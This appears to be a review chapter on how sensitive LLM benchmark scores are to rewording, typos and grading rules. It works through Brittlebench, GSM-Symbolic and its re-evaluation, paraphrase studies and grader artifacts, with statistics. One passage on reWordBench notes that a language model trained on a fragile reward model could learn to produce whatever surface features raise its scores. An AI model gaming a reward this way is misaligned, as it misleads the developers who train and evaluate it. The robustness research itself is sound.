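The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. For each group, it shows only the alteration that lowered accuracy the most, as the paper does in its main results. The last column is the unweighted average over all 15 alterations, calculated from their individual results.

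| Model | Original accuracy | Words and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Average of the four worst | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
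| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |

Reporting only the worst alteration in each group makes the drops look much larger than a typical one. Qwen3 8B lost 16.5 points with quotation marks at each end of the prompt, 1.6 points with line breaks and nothing with spaces, but the table shows only the first figure. Its average drop is 6.6 points over the four worst alterations and 2.4 over all fifteen. The method also hides improvements. All three kinds of paraphrase raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but the table shows a drop of zero.

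The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, comes from the weakest of the eight models on a single alteration, the quotation marks. Even with worked examples in the prompt, scores could fall this sharply, and the quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 27.3 points.

The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it wrote out very little intermediate working before answering. They chose this setting because many evaluators use it to save money, and they regard the results as a lower limit on what GPT-5 can do. The comparison with Claude is also imprecise. For words and spacing, resampling the six benchmarks gives a 95% interval of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's drop and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5's.

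Step-by-step reasoning may not reduce the drop much. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 reason this way under three of the word and spacing changes, its accuracy rose on both clean and altered questions, but the gap between them shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4. GPT-5, acting as a judge, also rated Claude's reasoning about two points lower out of 100 on the altered questions. The researchers suggest that reasoning can offset an alteration only if the alteration hasn't already damaged the reasoning itself.

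Accuracy generally falls further when questions are altered more heavily. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B fell fairly steadily as the number of typing errors rose, while extra spaces and line breaks had small and irregular effects. Applying two alterations in a row to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points, and their order affected the result.

Two other benchmarks require the model to write an answer instead of choosing one. On HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the models copied the broken words into their code. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, padding cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5% but Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5 points. Added material raised Llama's score from 53.8% to 65.6%. Since padding leaves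 every word of the problem intact, some of these score changes may come from how the grading program finds an answer in the model's output.

### When half of the variance comes from wording

Wording accounted for roughly half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models. For the two commercial models, total variance was smaller, and wording accounted for more than about 25% of it. The share was not clearly lower for larger open-weight models than for smaller ones.

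A model can have a share of half even when rewording lowers its score only slightly. Qwen3 32B's average drop over the 15 alterations was two points. The variance split counts both the questions that a model newly gets wrong and those it newly gets right, whereas these offset each other in the accuracy drop. The researchers acknowledge that a harsher set of alterations would raise every model's share. The shares can therefore be used to compare models tested on the same alterations, but not on different suites.

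The wording share can also rise just because a benchmark is nearly solved. Suppose a model can never answer 30 of 100 questions and gets each of the other 70 right in 90% of wordings. Its accuracy is 63% and its wording share is 27%. A later model can never answer two of the questions and gets each of the other 98 right in 90% of wordings. Its accuracy is 88% and its wording share is 85%. Both models are equally sensitive to wording on the questions they can answer, but the later model's share is higher because fewer consistently hard questions contribute to the item part.

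*Brittlebench* adds up the variance across models for each benchmark. Wording accounted for more than half of the total on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items accounted for most of it on the other four benchmarks. The paper attributes wording's high share on MMLU and GPQA to saturation, arguing that many models have reached a similar level on the material and now differ mostly in how stable they are under rewording.

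Guessing can raise the wording share, just as saturation can. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test has about a 25% chance of being right on every item in every wording, so its chance of success hardly differs between items and its wording share is close to 100%. GPQA is difficult enough that some of the weaker open-weight models were probably guessing on many questions. A high share could therefore mean that a benchmark is nearly solved or far too hard, and readers need the accuracy scores to tell which.

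### Paraphrases alone

Unlike a typing error or a stray quotation mark, a paraphrase gives a question that another person might naturally have asked. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) studied only paraphrases, but with many more models. They took about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, and had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each. They kept the answer options and their order the same. The 34 models ranged from very small ones to Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B. Each model's answer was the option number to which it gave the highest probability, so there was no random sampling.

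On average, a model gave the same answer to the original question and all five paraphrases for 70% to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 test sets for each benchmark by randomly picking one of the six versions of each question. They checked where each model's score on the original wording fell among its scores on these 1,000 sets. On MMLU, 28 models scored higher on the original wording than on the sampled sets, five scored about the same and one scored lower. Results on the other benchmarks were similar.

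The fact that 28 of 34 models fell is weak evidence of how far they fell, because averaging over MMLU's approximately 14,000 questions leaves the sampled scores very close together. If the wording part of the variance is 0.04, their standard deviation is only about 0.17 points, so an original score half a point above their average would beat nearly all of them.

Lunardi and colleagues plot the drops in accuracy but don't give an average. They report that accuracy averaged 54% across all models on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. The original scores average about 59% if benchmarks are weighted equally and about 55% if questions are. The average drop could therefore be anywhere from about one to five points, depending on how they calculated the 54%.

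A drop near the lower end would match *Brittlebench*, where paraphrasing was the mildest group of changes for most models and lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models and Llama 3.3 70B by at most 1.2 points. Both Llama 3.1 models in *Brittlebench* improved, however, so the two studies disagree about whether paraphrases nearly always lower scores. The paraphrases themselves may be one reason. GPT-4o wrote those in *Brittlebench*, and the paper suggests that a language model may make questions easier by putting them into more standard language. *Brittlebench* also let models write freely before giving a letter, while Lunardi and colleagues read the answer from a single step.

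Lunardi and colleagues let models reason five times and took a majority vote. Accuracy typically rose by less than three points, and consistency across wordings fell by about 7%. *Brittlebench* found a small benefit from reasoning, but with a stronger model and a different measure. Neither result suggests that reasoning removes models' sensitivity to wording.

Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but negatively correlated (−0.51) among smaller models. This is probably partly because some weak models chose the same option for every question. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores, between 22% and 27%, on every benchmark, as constant answers would produce. These six may include some of the five models whose MMLU scores did not change.

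### Changes in model rankings

The two studies seem to contradict each other most sharply on rankings, largely because they counted different things. *Brittlebench* reports that a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, while Lunardi and colleagues conclude that rankings stay relatively stable.

Each case in *Brittlebench* is one alteration applied to one benchmark, and the ranking, which covers only the six open-weight models, counts as changed if any two models swap places. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse, and found it was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Their 34 models form 561 pairs, so tau can stay above 0.9 with 28 of them reversed. Six models form only 15 pairs, so one swap between neighbours lowers tau to 0.87.

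The models in the paraphrase study were also further apart, with average scores from 24% to 87%. A change of a few points can easily swap the ranking of two models that are nearly level, but not of two that are 30 points apart.

The six open-weight models in *Brittlebench* also kept a fairly stable order when their scores were averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. When the prompt contained no worked examples, nine of the 15 alterations left the order unchanged, and each of the other six swapped one pair of adjacent models. Llama 3.1 70B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, which was 1.7 points ahead on the original questions, under all three paraphrases and one kind of added material. Quotation marks put Qwen3 4B above Qwen3 8B, and extra spaces put Qwen3 8B above Qwen3 32B.

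The models' order was less stable on single benchmarks, especially under padding. *Brittlebench* measures agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. The correlation averaged 0.91 for added spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typing errors, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. With six models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.94, and moving the top model down three places gives 0.66. Worked examples in the prompt made the order more stable, raising the correlation for typing errors to 0.95.

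Some of these changes might have happened even if the questions had not been altered. If models' answers vary from run to run, two models with nearly equal scores can change places when the same test is repeated. *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, and the 63% includes any such changes. One wording is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but confirming a lead of one or two points takes several wordings and repeated runs.

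### Rewording the input to a reward model

Rewording can also affect reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual test shows a reward model two answers to the same prompt and counts it as correct if it scores the better one higher, so guessing gets 50%.

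*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the inputs of a reward model test in ways that preserve the meaning or at least don't change which answer is better. The accuracy of leading reward models fell substantially, in some cases to well below 50%. Random guessing would score 50%, so a lower score means that the alteration systematically made the reward model prefer the worse answer. A language model trained on a reward model's scores could learn to produce whatever surface features raise them.

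Wu and colleagues also trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. These models lost less accuracy when the test was altered, even in ways other than paraphrasing. On one difficult part of the test, the loss was roughly half as large. Language models that used these reward models also produced better answers, winning up to 59% of comparisons against language models that used an ordinary reward model.

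### Counting repeats and variants together

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer among the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* has newer results, but its score combines rewording with repetition. Each of its 136 families has an original prompt and three variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models average 85.8% on this score.

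OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering correctly on 97.8% of single tries and passing 92.4% of families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. If Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in only 70% of families (0.978 to the power of 16), so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. In the families it fails, it gets about 29% of answers wrong on average, or four to five of the 16.

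A model could produce that pattern by always failing one of the four variants, or by failing each variant about one time in four. The table shows both cases for a model that has trouble with 12 of the 136 families and answers everything else correctly.

| | One variant always fails | Every variant fails one try in four |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single try | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Families with all 16 answers right | 91.2% | 91.3% |
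| Single prompts with all four tries right | 97.8% | 94.0% |

A model with the first fault answers any one prompt consistently, but changes between variants affect its answers. The second model is inconsistent even when the prompt stays the same, and rewording has no effect on it. Single-try and family scores barely distinguish the two. Kelly and colleagues also define a measure that does, the share of single prompts that a model gets right on all four tries. If this share is close to single-try accuracy, repetition adds few failures and most of the remaining gap comes from the variants.

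Even when the wording stays the same, a model can be much more likely to succeed at least once in several tries than to succeed in all of them. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models five times on each of 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, a method engineers use to simulate physical structures. The tasks did not change between attempts. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, had an estimated 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. A low all-tries score is therefore not by itself evidence of sensitivity to wording. The 19-point gap does not show how much repetition contributes to the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, because the programming tasks are much harder than elementary questions.

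The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* also differ from ordinary paraphrases. According to Faisal, they may change the objects or layout as well as the wording while keeping the same logic, so the correct answer can change and one variant may be harder than another. Many of the differences are visual. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 of the 136 families include images and that mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of wrong answers. A family score therefore measures how reliably a model interprets images more than how well it handles reworded questions.

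Kelly and colleagues also filtered the original prompts, keeping only those that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. This favours prompts on which models are unreliable, so the family scores probably understate how consistent models are on everyday questions.

Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original prompts, even though the exam kept only prompts that at least three of four raters got right. A person with that accuracy who made independent errors would complete only 21% of families under the 16-answer rule. Human errors probably cluster too, which would raise that figure, but the models' 85.8% is not evidence that models are less consistent than people.

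## Apparent drops caused by chance, added difficulty or grading

When a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on an altered test, the model may not be robust to the alteration. But the drop may also be due to chance, the altered items may be harder for anyone, or the grading program may have marked some right answers wrong.

### Testing whether a drop is chance

The standard check, McNemar's test, uses only the items whose result changed. Items that the model got right both times or wrong both times carry no information about whether the alteration does harm. If it does none overall, each changed item is as likely to be gained as lost, like the toss of a fair coin. With L lost items and G gained ones, the test computes

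p = 2 × P(X ≥ the larger of L and G)

where X is the number of heads in L + G fair tosses. The result is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the alteration makes no difference. Researchers usually call a drop statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

Model A from the worked example lost 100 items and gained 50 on a test of 1,000. The p-value is below 0.0001, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. On a test of 100 items with the same proportions, the model would lose 10 and gain 5. Accuracy would still drop by five points, but the p-value would be 0.30, because 15 coin tosses split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about three times in ten.

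An interval around the drop shows the same thing in more useful units. The standard error of the drop is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N

For 1,000 items, this gives a drop of 5 points with a 95% margin of about 2.4 points either way. For 100 items, the margin is 7.5 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small improvement to a drop of more than 12 points.

Two models with the same drop on the same number of items can also have different p-values. A model that loses 50 correct answers and gains none has a p-value of practically zero. One that loses 250 and gains 200 has a p-value of about 0.02, because a surplus of 50 losses is less surprising when 450 answers changed.

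### Fifty variants of one question

McNemar's test assumes that items are independent, which is false when many altered items come from the same original. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, 5,000 in all. A model that can't handle a price that changes after ten minutes will probably fail most of the 50 variants of a problem that includes one, and together those failures are little more than one piece of evidence about its ability.

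The clustering is strong in practice. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 models and counted the problems that each model got either all right or all wrong across every version, including the original. The share ranged from 10% of problems for Google's gemma-7b to 56% for gemma-2-27b-it.

The variance split used for wordings shows how much this matters. If B is the part of the variance that lies between problems and W the part that lies between variants of one problem, then with n problems and m variants of each,

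variance of the average accuracy = B/n + W/(nm)

A model with 75% accuracy has a total variance of 0.1875. If half of this is variance between problems (B) and half is variance between variants of the same problem (W), a test with 100 problems and 50 variants of each has a margin of error of about 6.1 points. Treating the 5,000 variants as independent would give a margin of 1.2 points, but they provide only about as much precision as 196 unrelated questions. Raising the number of variants per problem to 5,000 would only reduce the margin to 6.0 points, while doubling the number of problems would reduce it to 4.3.

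Pairing removes part of this error from the accuracy drop because a problem that is hard in one version tends to be hard in the other. To use the pairing, an evaluator can subtract each problem's average score on its variants from its score on the original and treat the 100 differences as the data. Resampling whole problems, as Aditi did with whole programs, has the same effect.

### Models that answer differently each time

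When a model's answers vary from run to run, some results change even when the test is unaltered. Suppose a model always gets 700 of 1,000 items right, always gets 100 wrong, and gets each of the other 200 right half the time. Its average accuracy is 80%, but if the evaluator runs the same test twice, about 50 right answers will become wrong on the second run and about 50 wrong answers will become right.

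The accuracy drop between those two runs is about zero, and McNemar's test would not usually find a difference. Conditional robustness, however, is only 94%, and worst-case accuracy is 75%. Both scores suggest fragility even though the test items were not altered. If the same model then got 100 previously correct items wrong after they were altered, about 50 of those errors would be expected from rerunning the model on the original items.

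To account for chance, evaluators can run the original items several times and report the same scores for one original run against another. Only losses beyond that baseline should be attributed to the alteration. Always choosing the most probable next word removes most of the randomness, but some commercial services do not offer that setting. Mirzadeh and colleagues could not use it with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, whose responses to identical prompts varied.

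The baseline matters most when a study keeps only items the model has already answered correctly. Of the 800 items the imaginary model got right on the first run, about 100 were right by luck, and the model will get half of those wrong on the next run whatever their wording.

### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

Added difficulty is harder to rule out, and the dispute over GSM-Symbolic shows why. Researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic from 100 GSM8K test problems, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned each problem into a template by marking its names and numbers as variables, and wrote conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a number of people to be whole. They checked ten variants of each template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

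They then tested 25 models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, followed by the question. The 5,000 variants were divided into 50 sets of 100, each containing one variant of every problem. Each model therefore had 50 scores on the variants and one on the original problems. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was above the centre of the 50 variant scores.

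Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy. Changing the numbers lowered it, and changing both lowered it further. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also concluded more broadly that current language models could not reason logically and instead reproduced reasoning steps seen in training.

They thought two further experiments supported that conclusion. In the first, they added one or two conditions to each problem, such as a discount on bills above $10. With two added, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini fell from 80.7% to 37.5%, and that of GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88.0%. In the second, called GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that doesn't affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted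 the five. Phi-3-mini scored 18.0% on these problems, GPT-4o 63.1% and o1-preview 77.4%.

### What the re-evaluation found

Długosz and colleagues repeated the main comparison with 20 of the open-weight models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They left out the extra conditions and the irrelevant remarks. For each model they fitted an equation that gives every problem its own level of difficulty:

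logit(P(correct)) = a + b × variant + u(problem)

Here "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, and u is the problem's own difficulty. The coefficient b is the effect of being a variant, and exponentiating it gives an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer on a variant divided by the odds on the original. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds halve. To estimate how much the result could vary by chance, they refitted the equation 2,000 times on random resamples of whole problems.

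Only eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Testing 20 models at the 0.05 level would produce one false positive on average even if no model were affected. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still had a significant drop.

Their other objection was that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. To account for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that 10 counts as 1 and 1,000 as 3, and included this total, the question's load, in the equation. The table shows the results for the eight models before and after load was included.

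| Model | Originals | Variants | Drop in points | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with number load held constant | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 20.3 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 8.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 8.2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 7.9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 7.6 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
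| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 7.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 6.9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

Half of the effects stopped being significant, but an effect can lose significance without disappearing. For Phi-3.5-mini, number size seems to explain a large part of the drop, since the odds ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.59. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio rises only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the effect loses significance because the p value rises from 0.03 to 0.08.

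Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection about arithmetic. They acknowledged that the variants had more three-digit answers, but showed that models such as gemma-2-9b calculate almost perfectly with numbers of that size. When they extracted the equations from the responses of gemma-2-9b-it, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. Even this small difference can matter, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. If a problem takes four calculations and errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic alone could then account for about two points of this model's 3.4-point drop in the re-evaluation.

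### What survives of the original claim

The lack of a significant drop for 12 models is only weak evidence that their accuracy held up. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. With 100 problems and one answer to each original, the analysis could not reliably detect a drop of that size. Every significant drop was at least 6.9 points, and no non-significant drop was larger than 7.1. Most of the 12 probably did somewhat worse on the variants, but 100 problems are too few to estimate the drop precisely for any one model.

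All 20 models answered the same 100 original questions, so the 19 drops are not independent evidence. If those originals happened to be easier than the transformed versions, perhaps because their numbers were smaller, every model's accuracy would appear to drop.

The largest drop is also poor evidence of faulty reasoning. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote the worked examples so that models answered with a short Python function, which a computer then ran, phi-2 scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It could evidently work out which calculations the variants needed but had trouble carrying them out. For five of the eight models, the drop was not significant under any of four alternative prompts, although gemma-2-9b still fell 5.5 points under one of them.

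The re-evaluation did not cover the experiments with added conditions and irrelevant remarks, where the drops are far too large to be chance. But problems with two extra conditions are harder, so lower scores on them are weak evidence of poor robustness. The irrelevant remarks are better evidence because they leave the correct answer unchanged, though some are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more the loaves of bread in an order cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A person might well suppose that the donation matters, and testing people on these questions would show how often they do.

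The evidence suggests that many language models of 2024 did somewhat worse when the numbers changed, partly because the arithmetic got harder, and that irrelevant remarks often misled them. It does not show that language models in general cannot reason. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the unmodified problems and 94.9% on the variants, and all the models in both studies are now old.

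In the results table of *GSM-Symbolic*, five base models have exactly the same average and spread on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions. Different models are unlikely to match that closely, so some scores are probably listed under the wrong model. In the table, Llama-3-8B improves by 13.6 points on the variants, but in the re-evaluation it fell by 7.6 points. Długosz and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to changed model versions.

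### The reply about ideal reasoners

Mirzadeh and colleagues have defended their statistics against a 2025 critique by Desi Ivanova and colleagues. Mirzadeh's team had compared the 50 set scores with the original score as though the original score were known exactly. For Phi-3-mini, the original score was 85.0%, and the 50 sets averaged 80.7% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Averaging 50 scores reduces the standard error to about 0.4 points, so the 4.3-point gap looks like ten standard errors.

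But the original score is a single result on 100 questions. If the originals were no different from any other set of variants, their score would be like a 51st draw from the same distribution. A draw 4.3 points from the average is about 1.5 standard deviations away, and a gap at least that large happens roughly one time in seven. The re-evaluation found no significant drop for this model either.

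Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in their reply that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. The critics treat a model's answers as draws with some probability of success. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner would instead solve all copies of a problem that differ only in names, or none of them, so its conditional robustness would be 100% and its scores on the 50 sets would hardly vary. gemma-2-9b fell short of this even when only the names changed.

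This argument about consistency is fair, and the measurement behind it doesn't depend on number size. But it doesn't show that accuracy drops, because a model can be inconsistent without any drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that people also fall short of perfect consistency, but expect them to vary very little on such simple sums.

### Keeping the numbers small

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to control difficulty by making small changes and avoiding large numbers. A language model first writes the formula behind a problem, and a program checks that the formula gives the known answer. The model then proposes new values and lists the phrases to replace, and the program makes the replacements and recalculates the answer. In one example, a girl who sold clips to 48 friends in April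 and half as many in May instead sells to 30 in April and a fifth as many in May. The formula is the same and the numbers are no bigger, though a fifth may still be harder to work out than a half.

Barker and colleagues started from 1,885 GSM8K problems that OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS had answered correctly, and kept 732 altered problems after strict checks. GPT-OSS got 87.8% of the altered problems right, DeepSeek-R1 80.6% and Google's Gemma4 74.2%. They report these results as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points, all measured from a baseline of 100%.

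Only GPT-OSS had scored 100% on the originals, because the researchers selected problems it had answered correctly. Some of those right answers may have been lucky, and a second run on the originals would show how many. The other two models started below 100%, so their drops were smaller than their scores on the transformed problems suggest. Gemma4 answered 1,627 of the full set of 2,000 originals correctly, and GPT-OSS missed 115. Gemma4 must therefore have got between 1,512 and 1,627 of the 1,885 source problems right, or 80% to 86%. If the 732 retained problems were typical of the 1,885, its drop was between 6 and 12 points. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1 gives 1 to 7 points. The true drops could be larger, because short, simple problems were probably more likely to pass the checks, which would raise the starting accuracy.

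DeepSeek-R1's accuracy may even have risen on MAWPS, a collection of simpler word problems, despite the reported drop. It solved 88.4% of all the original problems and 96.6% of the altered ones. It solved at most 92.2% of the source problems, and the pipeline kept 94% of those source problems.

The two runs may also have differed in other ways. GPT-OSS averaged 25 seconds per original MAWPS problem and 8 seconds per altered one, a gap that changing the numbers in the problems is unlikely to explain. Barker and colleagues also note that the grading program may have counted cut-off or unreadable responses as errors. Rerunning each model on the 732 original problems, with the settings used for the altered versions, would replace the assumed 100% with a measured baseline.

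### Searching for the hardest variants

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) argue in *LPDS* that random variants make models look too robust, because the few that cause errors rarely appear in a sample. Their method instead searches a template's permitted names and numbers for the variants that are hardest for a given model.

The measure of difficulty comes from the model's response. For each template, the researchers collect 200 responses in which the model solved a variant correctly, and record the average activity in one of its internal layers. A new response is "difficult" if its own activity, h, lies far from theirs:

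distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the 200 and Σ describes how they vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where correct responses hardly differ. On GSM-Symbolic templates, a wrong response from Llama-3.1-8B had a larger distance than a right one 80% of the time. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 most difficult variants found so far and repeats this 15 times. After six rounds, the model got all 16 variants wrong for the typical template.

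Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy was 17.6% lower on all the variants the search examined than on the original GSM8K problems, and 9.7% lower on an equal number of random variants. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped by only 2.3%, even on the variants the search examined.

These results show that hard variants exist and that random sampling understates the worst case, but they don't show why those variants are hard. The distance is almost a detector of wrong answers, so a high value may reflect awkward arithmetic as easily as a failure to follow the problem. In the examples that Mondorf and colleagues inspected, responses at medium distances mostly contained small arithmetic errors, while the most distant ones were badly wrong. Like an attack, the search depends on the model under test and tends to pick out any faulty variants that a template allows. The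 average over random variants remains the better estimate of ordinary performance.

The difficult variants were useful for training. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest third of the variants it had failed raised its accuracy on new templates from 69.3% to 83.0%, while fine-tuning on the easiest third raised it to 72.9%.

### When the grader misses right answers

Grading can also cause an apparent drop. Many evaluators grade with fixed rules, such as looking for a number after the words "The final answer is". Another common rule takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. If an altered prompt leads a model to phrase its answers differently, such rules may mark right answers wrong.

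Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from grading. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates changed the instructions and the answer format, for example from letters to numbers, but not the questions. They graded responses by fixed rules where such rules existed, and also had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each response matched the correct answer.

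The largest contrast was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions. Under fixed rules, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 scores with so small a deviation can differ by at most about 0.025.)

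Model rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates. The fixed rules covered only the four open-weight models, so the middle column is the fair comparison.

| Benchmark | Fixed rules, four models | Model judge, same four models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
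| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA Diamond, rankings of the same four models still agreed only moderately when the judge graded them. Agreement was higher for seven models, probably in part because the three commercial models are easier to tell apart from the rest.

The judge alone does not explain the change on these three benchmarks, because Hua and colleagues also changed how they obtained the answers. The fixed rule compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read the models' written answers. Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, suggest that a careful rule can be as stable as a model judge. The rules there graded written answers and could recognise equivalent expressions, and rankings agreed equally well under the rules and the judge, at 0.96.

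### How far this reaches other studies

The result casts the most doubt on studies that vary the instructions or the answer format and then grade by a rule suited to one format. It applies less to studies that change only the question. Lunardi and colleagues also took the most probable option as the answer, but they did not change the options or their order. A poorly suited grading rule would therefore lower a model's score by about the same amount on every paraphrase, and most of that error would cancel out in the accuracy drop.

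*Brittlebench* is an intermediate case. Its models wrote freely before giving a letter, and alterations such as quotation marks around the prompt could change the format of the response. Checking the saved responses could show how many of the resulting errors were unreadable answers. If 1% of responses to the original prompts and 6% of responses to the altered ones contain no recognisable letter, up to five percentage points of the drop come from the format of the answers.

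Some of these failures are still real. When Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the unaltered problems fell from 55% to 21%, and many of its responses were empty. An empty response is wrong under any grading method. It is weak evidence about a model's arithmetic, but it matters to anyone using the model.

### What a model judge can miss

Average accuracy can stay level across templates even when individual answers change between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people grade the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 32% on MATH and 48% on GPQA Diamond. Because people graded these answers, the fixed grading rules cannot have caused this variation, though the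 researchers present the other 73% of questions as evidence that templates hardly matter. Average accuracy stayed level because gains and losses roughly cancelled.

People found that Gemma-2's results were consistent across the 12 templates on 86% of the sampled ARC-Challenge questions. Its worst-case accuracy on that sample was therefore at most 86%, although its average accuracy on the whole benchmark was 90%. Grading explains most of the large spread in average scores, but individual answers still vary a good deal with the template.

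Judges also make errors. A judge that is given the correct answer may accept a vague response that is compatible with it, or one that mentions several options. A lenient judge makes the measured drop smaller even though the model is no more robust, and a judge that accepted every response would show no drop at all. Hua and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with people, so it was probably not very lenient on these benchmarks.

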